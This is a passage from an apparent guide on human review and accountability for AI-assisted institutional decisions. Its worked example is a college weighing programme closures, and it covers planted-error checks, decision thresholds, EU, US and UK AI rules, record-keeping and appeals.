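A larger random sample can also measure the error rate. For *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students compared 198 randomly chosen passages from financial reports with a model's description of each, and accuracy was 73%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the range is about 67% to 79%. The students saw the model's answers while judging the passages, so automation bias may have inflated the figure.

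An office can plant errors to measure the reviewer's detection rate instead of assuming it is 60%. Suppose a colleague changes ten figures in a copy of the college's table and lists the changes. The reviewer finds six of the ten, along with three real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the table originally had about 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 real errors, so about two remain. However, finding six out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, particularly if the colleague only changes digits, so some should be omissions or wrong definitions. Reviewers should know that the office plants errors, but not where they are, and the altered copy must never become the final version.

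### A review plan for the example college

The college's decision could close a programme, so it justifies about four working days of review. The analyst who ran the model answers questions but does not approve the work. None of the four reviewers reports to the administrator who commissioned the analysis.

| Reviewer | When | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Day 1, before the memo circulates | Estimates each programme's change in intake and lists changes to codes or definitions | The registrar's own records, but no model output |
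| Accountant from the finance office | Days 1 to 3 | Recalculates selected programmes from the written question | Registration system and data dictionary, but not the script or memo |
| Systems analyst from the IT office | Days 1 to 3 | Reads the script decision by decision, then reads a second model's comments | Script, data dictionary and log of versions, with the results hidden |
| Review lead from another college | Days 4 and 5 | Merges the findings and organises the final check | Everything |

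The accountant recalculates every programme that the memo calls declining and ten others chosen at random. The analyst supplies the names in one mixed list, so the accountant can't tell which programmes are at risk.

On day 4, the accountant and the systems analyst receive the memo and its appendix, which has 240 figures. Both check every figure in the memo. They divide a random sample of 99 figures from the appendix between them, in a copy that contains ten planted errors. Heads of the affected programmes also receive the relevant data and have a week to correct facts about their programmes, in as much detail as they like. They can't veto a result, because they have a stake in it.

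Every reviewer can stop the memo by adding an entry to a shared list. Only the review lead can close an entry, with a written explanation, and the administrator who commissioned the work cannot. Four findings stop the memo automatically:

- **An unexplained surprise.** A result differs from the registrar's estimate by 20 percentage points or more. An estimate of no change in Biology would have exposed the false 20% fall.
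- **A failed recalculation.** The accountant's figure differs from the model's, even slightly, and nobody can explain why.
- **A real error in the random sample.** The analyst finds the cause, corrects every figure it affects and runs the analysis again. The reviewers then check a new sample.
- **Poor vigilance.** The reviewers find fewer than seven of the ten planted errors. Someone else then repeats the check. The threshold of seven is the college's own choice.

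## Deciding, recording and answering for the decision

Once the reviewers have closed every entry on their list, the administrator has to decide what to do. Even a carefully checked analysis leaves some doubt about whether a decline is real. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the consequences of each possible mistake.

### How sure the college has to be

The college could close a programme whose apparent decline was only chance, or keep a programme that really is declining. Suppose a wrong closure would cost $3 million in lost fees, redundancy payments and rebuilding, and a wrong retention would cost $1 million in subsidies. If p is the probability that the decline is real, the average cost of each option is:

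- closing: (1 − p) × $3 million, because closing is a mistake only if the decline isn't real
- keeping: p × $1 million, because keeping is a mistake only if the decline is real

Closing is cheaper when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 3, which means when p is greater than 3 ÷ 4. The general rule is to act if

probability that the decline is real > cost of a wrong cut ÷ (cost of a wrong cut + cost of a wrong retention).

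In this case the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%.

Both costs are estimates, so the threshold is uncertain too. If a wrong closure could cost between $2 million and $5 million, the threshold lies between 67% and 83%. A probability of 95% is high enough anywhere in that range, but 75% falls within it, so the college would need better cost estimates. The administrator should write the costs down before seeing the results, and include losses to students and staff as well as those in the college's accounts.

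A real decline isn't always a reason to close a programme. Accounting still attracts 70 new students a year and may earn more than it spends. For a closure, p should therefore be the probability both that the programme is declining and that closing it would save money. The college's enrolment file contains no evidence on whether closing it would save money.

### How likely a flagged decline is to be real

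The p-value is not the probability that a decline detected by the college's test is real. To estimate that probability, the college needs to know how common real declines are, what share of them its test detects and how often the test gives a false alarm.

Suppose that 10% of programmes are truly declining, and that the test flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others as declining. Among 1,000 such programmes, the test would flag 80 of the 100 declining ones and 45 of the other 900. A flagged decline is then real in

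80 ÷ (80 + 45) = 64%

of cases. This is below the 75% threshold, so the college shouldn't close a programme on the strength of the flag alone.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, the test always detects 80% of real declines.

| Programmes truly declining | Flag is real, if 5% of the others get a false flag | Flag is real, if 2.5% of the others get a false flag |
|---|---|---|
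| 5% | 46% | 63% |
| 10% | 64% | 78% |
| 20% | 80% | 89% |
| 30% | 87% | 93% |

The last column fits a standard test at the 5% level, because about half of that test's false alarms are rises rather than falls. The college can estimate the share of programmes in decline by counting how many kept shrinking over several years in its older records. With only 40 programmes, that estimate will be rough, so the administrator should try more than one value.

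Accounting's decline is much more certain than these figures suggest, because it remained significant after the strict Bonferroni correction. With 40 programmes, the corrected test wrongly flags about one unchanged programme in 800. Even if 10% of programmes are declining and the test detects 60% of declines as large as Accounting's, about 98% of the programmes it flags will really be declining.

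For a small programme such as History, the lack of a flag barely changes the probability that student numbers have fallen, because the strict test detects only about 15% of falls from 25 students to 15. If the probability of such a fall was 10% before the test, it is still about 9% after the test raises no flag. That is far below the threshold for closing History, but the college should check the programme again next year.

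### What another year of evidence is worth

If a flag is 64% likely to be real, an independent second test on new data would settle the decision either way. The probability rises to 97% if the second test also flags the programme and falls to 27% if it doesn't.

The second test has to use new students, because repeating the analysis on the same file would reproduce the same chance variation. Next autumn's intake would work, but comparing it with the same earlier years makes the two tests slightly less independent, so 97% is a little too high.

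Waiting also has a price. Suppose that running a truly declining programme for one more year loses $250,000. The average costs of the three options are then:

| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Close now | $1,080,000 |
| Keep the programme without testing again | $640,000 |
| Wait a year, then close only if the second test agrees | $310,000 |

Waiting is the cheapest option here, but it wouldn't be if the extra year cost enough. For example, a college that may run out of cash by spring can't wait for the autumn census.

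### Pauses, phased cuts and pilots

The threshold rule also works for smaller steps, which usually need less certainty. Suppose a lecturer retires and the college considers leaving the post empty for a year. Leaving it empty would cost $60,000 in disruption if the decline isn't real, and filling it would waste $90,000 if the decline is real. The threshold is therefore 60 ÷ (60 + 90), or 40%. A 64% probability is too low to justify a closure but high enough to justify delaying the appointment.

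Some pauses are harder to reverse than they look. If the college stops admitting students to a programme for a year, it loses their fees for the whole length of the degree, and good teachers may leave. It also cannot use that year's intake to measure demand, because the intake will be zero whatever the demand was. Even announcing that a programme is under review may put off applicants and cause the decline the college wanted to test for. A pause in hiring has less effect on applications.

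With a phased cut, the college takes one step and decides in advance what will trigger the next. For example, it could leave one Accounting post empty until the October 2027 census. If fewer than 65 new students arrive, the post moves to another department. If more than 85 arrive, Accounting can fill it. If the number is between 65 and 85, the college makes a new decision. The upper threshold is as necessary as the lower one, because a temporary cut with no condition for ending it can easily become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

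A pilot reallocation tests a change in a few places first. A hospital that wants to move nurses according to a model's forecast could do so for two months on four wards, chosen at random from eight, and compare their waiting times and patient safety with those of the other four. With so few wards, the trial would detect only a large effect, but it could expose practical problems, such as nurses who lack training for their new ward.

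In an emergency, the hospital may have to move nurses within the hour. It can accept weaker evidence for that decision because it can move them back at the next shift, as long as both wards stay safe until then.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under its human oversight rule, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A further paragraph, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and remain aware of automation bias.

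Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, have their own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must:

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using it at the workplace
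- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and public services. Systems already in use by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties were delayed partly because technical standards were lacking. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

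When the duties start, many allocation decisions will probably fall outside them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive. The education uses on the list all concern individual students, such as deciding whom to admit or which school a child attends. The rules therefore cover a district that uses a model to assign individual children to schools, but probably not one that uses a model to set the number of places at each school. They also appear not to cover closing a programme because of its enrolment counts.

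A project can move into the high-risk category as it develops. If the college closes a programme and then asks a model which lecturers to dismiss, the Act's employment rules would probably apply. Adding a human reviewer would not take the system out of the category because, according to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. A system that only does preparatory work may be exempt if it doesn't profile people.

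The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's general principles for them (2026) note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

Any organisation in the EU that uses AI at work, including a college that uses it to analyse enrolments, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Before the 2026 regulation softened this duty, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

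Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should require awareness of automation bias or regulate the risk itself. The evidence on human review supports their doubt, since trained doctors still followed a model's wrong advice. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy association IAPP, suggests a more practical test of oversight, which requires a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for raising problems and a record of what happened. The college's review plan, with its four findings that stop the memo, would provide most of these.

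### US federal guidance

In April 2025, the director of the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), to federal agencies. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects certain interests, including a person's or organisation's access to education, government programmes and critical public services.

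For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before using it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also train the staff who use the system, monitor its performance, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

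The memorandum lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact if AI is a principal basis for the decision. Several involve allocation, such as allocating care under public insurance, deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit, and moving federal workers to new tasks or teams. Cancelling a contract or grant isn't on the list, but it could still meet the general definition of high-impact because that covers organisations as well as individuals.

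Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on whether the model's output was the "principal basis" for a decision, and the agency itself judges this. Human oversight alone doesn't remove a use from the category, but an agency could argue that the model only produced a first list and that officials made the decisions, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did about its contract review. An agency can also exempt a small, short pilot, or waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers.

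The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, not to colleges, school districts or state hospitals. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a service can't rely on it alone to challenge the decision.

### UK guidance on analysis

The UK guidance that best fits the college's decision is mainly about analysis in general. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) covers analysis for government by any method, from spreadsheets to AI. It applies especially to business-critical analysis, which includes any analysis that significantly influences funding or operations.

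The book uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice that analysts must either follow or explain why they haven't. All analysis shall have some independent assurance and some documentation. The book defines four roles:

- The **commissioner** asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose.
- The **analyst** designs the work, carries it out and does the first checks.
- The **assurer** reviews those checks, adds others and reports errors.
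- The **approver** examines the work of both and confirms that the checking was adequate.

One person may hold several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. This rule would be useful for a college whose institutional research office has only one employee.

The amount of checking should match the risk. If there isn't enough time to check everything, the Government Analysis Function advises checking the riskiest parts first and telling the commissioner what risks remain. An assurance statement records the checks and known limitations. The book treats AI as a "black box", a system whose internal workings people can't easily see, and requires the same assessment of business risk as for other methods.

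The UK Government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, updates the Generative AI Framework, which the Aqua Book still cites. The government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) advises departments to publish lists of their business-critical models, so that outsiders know which calculations influence public decisions.

All this guidance is written for government, but a college can adopt it voluntarily. It is a better starting point than the EU or US texts because it covers the quality of the analysis even when nobody is making a decision about an individual.

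| Decision | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | US memorandum | UK AQuA Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| A college closes a programme because its intake is falling | Probably not high-risk | Not covered | Voluntary |
| A district sets the number of places at each school | Probably not high-risk | Not covered | Voluntary |
| A district uses AI to assign individual children to schools | High-risk | Not covered | Voluntary |
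| A national agency cancels an organisation's grant | Probably not high-risk | Possibly high-impact | Covered |
| A national agency uses AI to choose employees to dismiss | Probably high-risk | Presumed high-impact, if AI is a principal basis | Covered |

Other laws, including those on employment, discrimination, contracts and privacy, still apply to the decisions that these texts leave out. The humanities grants case, for example, depended on constitutional rights and legal authority. A college should ask its lawyers about the decision as well as the use of AI.

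### What the file should hold

A student, a union or an auditor may question the decision years later, when the analyst has left and the model is no longer available. The college needs a file that lets someone else follow the work from the original question to the signed decision.

| Item | What to keep | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The dated plan and every later change to it | Whether anyone changed the question after seeing results |
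| Data | A read-only copy, its export date and the data dictionary | Whether the figures come from the right records |
| Model | The exact version, its settings, the tools it could use and the date of each run | Whether a known fault in that version could have affected the work |
| Prompts | Complete conversations, including any standing instructions | Whether the wording encouraged a particular answer |
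| Code | The scripts, their output and the versions of the software | Whether the same data still produce the same figures |
| Discarded runs | Every run, its result and the reason for removing it | Whether the college chose a convenient result |
| Review | Each finding, the response to it and the number of planted errors found | How thorough the review was |
| Decision | The name of the person who decided, the date, the options, the estimated costs and the reasons | Who is responsible, and why they chose this option |

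A product name such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude" doesn't identify the model, because it can cover many versions. Even with the exact version, running the prompt again may produce a different answer, so the code and data matter most for reproducing the figures. Before the administrator signs, a colleague who wasn't involved should run the saved script on the saved data and confirm that it produces the table in the memo.

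Discarded runs are the easiest item to lose because people tend to delete work they don't intend to use. Gerard raises similar questions about AI in government statistics, including who or what selects the data, when staff reject results and how they explain the limitations to users.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short for a programme closure. If students need four years to finish their degrees, the college should keep the file until the last of them has left and any time limit for legal action has passed. Student records need restricted access, so the college should store them separately from the parts of the file it plans to publish.

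The decision itself fits on half a page:

> **Accounting, December 2026.** The college will keep one post vacant until it has the October 2027 census. It will not close the programme. Accounting's average intake fell by 32% between 2022–2023 and 2025–2026, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the college has no figures on what closure would save. The post will move to another department if fewer than 65 new students arrive in 2027, and Accounting can fill it if more than 85 arrive. A language model wrote the analysis code and drafted the report. The reviewers' findings are in the file. The provost made this decision and will answer questions about it.

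The provost's name and signature go underneath. A committee can vote on the decision, but the record should name the person accountable for it. The AQuA Book similarly allows a committee to fill a role but requires one individual, such as its chair, to have overall accountability.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Staff and students often know things that the data don't show, so the college should tell them about a proposed cut before the decision is final. The notice should include the proposal, the figures for their programme, how the college used a model, the name of the person who will decide and the deadline for a response. Four weeks to respond would be reasonable for a closure. A deadline of a few hours, like the one a Veterans Affairs employee described, leaves little chance of correcting a mistake.

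After the decision, the people affected need reasons they can test. Nobody can check or reply to a statement like "An AI analysis identified your programme as declining". A useful explanation gives the measure, the years, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the rule the college applied and the alternatives it rejected. A lecturer could then point out, for example, that the college had limited the programme to 70 places in 2026 and turned other applicants away.

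An appeal should be possible on at least these grounds:

- The data or the calculation contain an error.
- The college didn't follow its own rule.
- Relevant information was missing.
- The decision is unreasonable even if the figures are right.

The last ground matters because an accurate count can't determine how much the college should value a small programme. The person who hears the appeal must have access to the whole file and the power to reverse the decision, and must not have made or reviewed it. Until the appeal is over, the college shouldn't take steps it can't undo, such as issuing redundancy notices.

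A college with a budget gap can't let appeals run for a year. Fixed deadlines help, and a small, reversible step may need only a quick review by another manager. The US memorandum likewise lets agencies adapt an existing appeals process for decisions made with AI.

A successful appeal may reveal an error that affects other people. If Biology shows that a join dropped its new students, the analyst has to check every programme that the same script counted, including those whose staff didn't appeal. The number of appeals is a poor measure of accuracy, because people who lack time, confidence or access to the data may not appeal even when the decision is wrong.

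The college also has to answer for errors it discovers itself. After the UK's Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25, it investigated why its checks had missed the error, then commissioned and published an independent review. The Government Analysis Function reports that the reviewers praised the team for taking responsibility. A college that finds an error should tell everyone affected, correct the figures and decide again, even if it has already moved the money.
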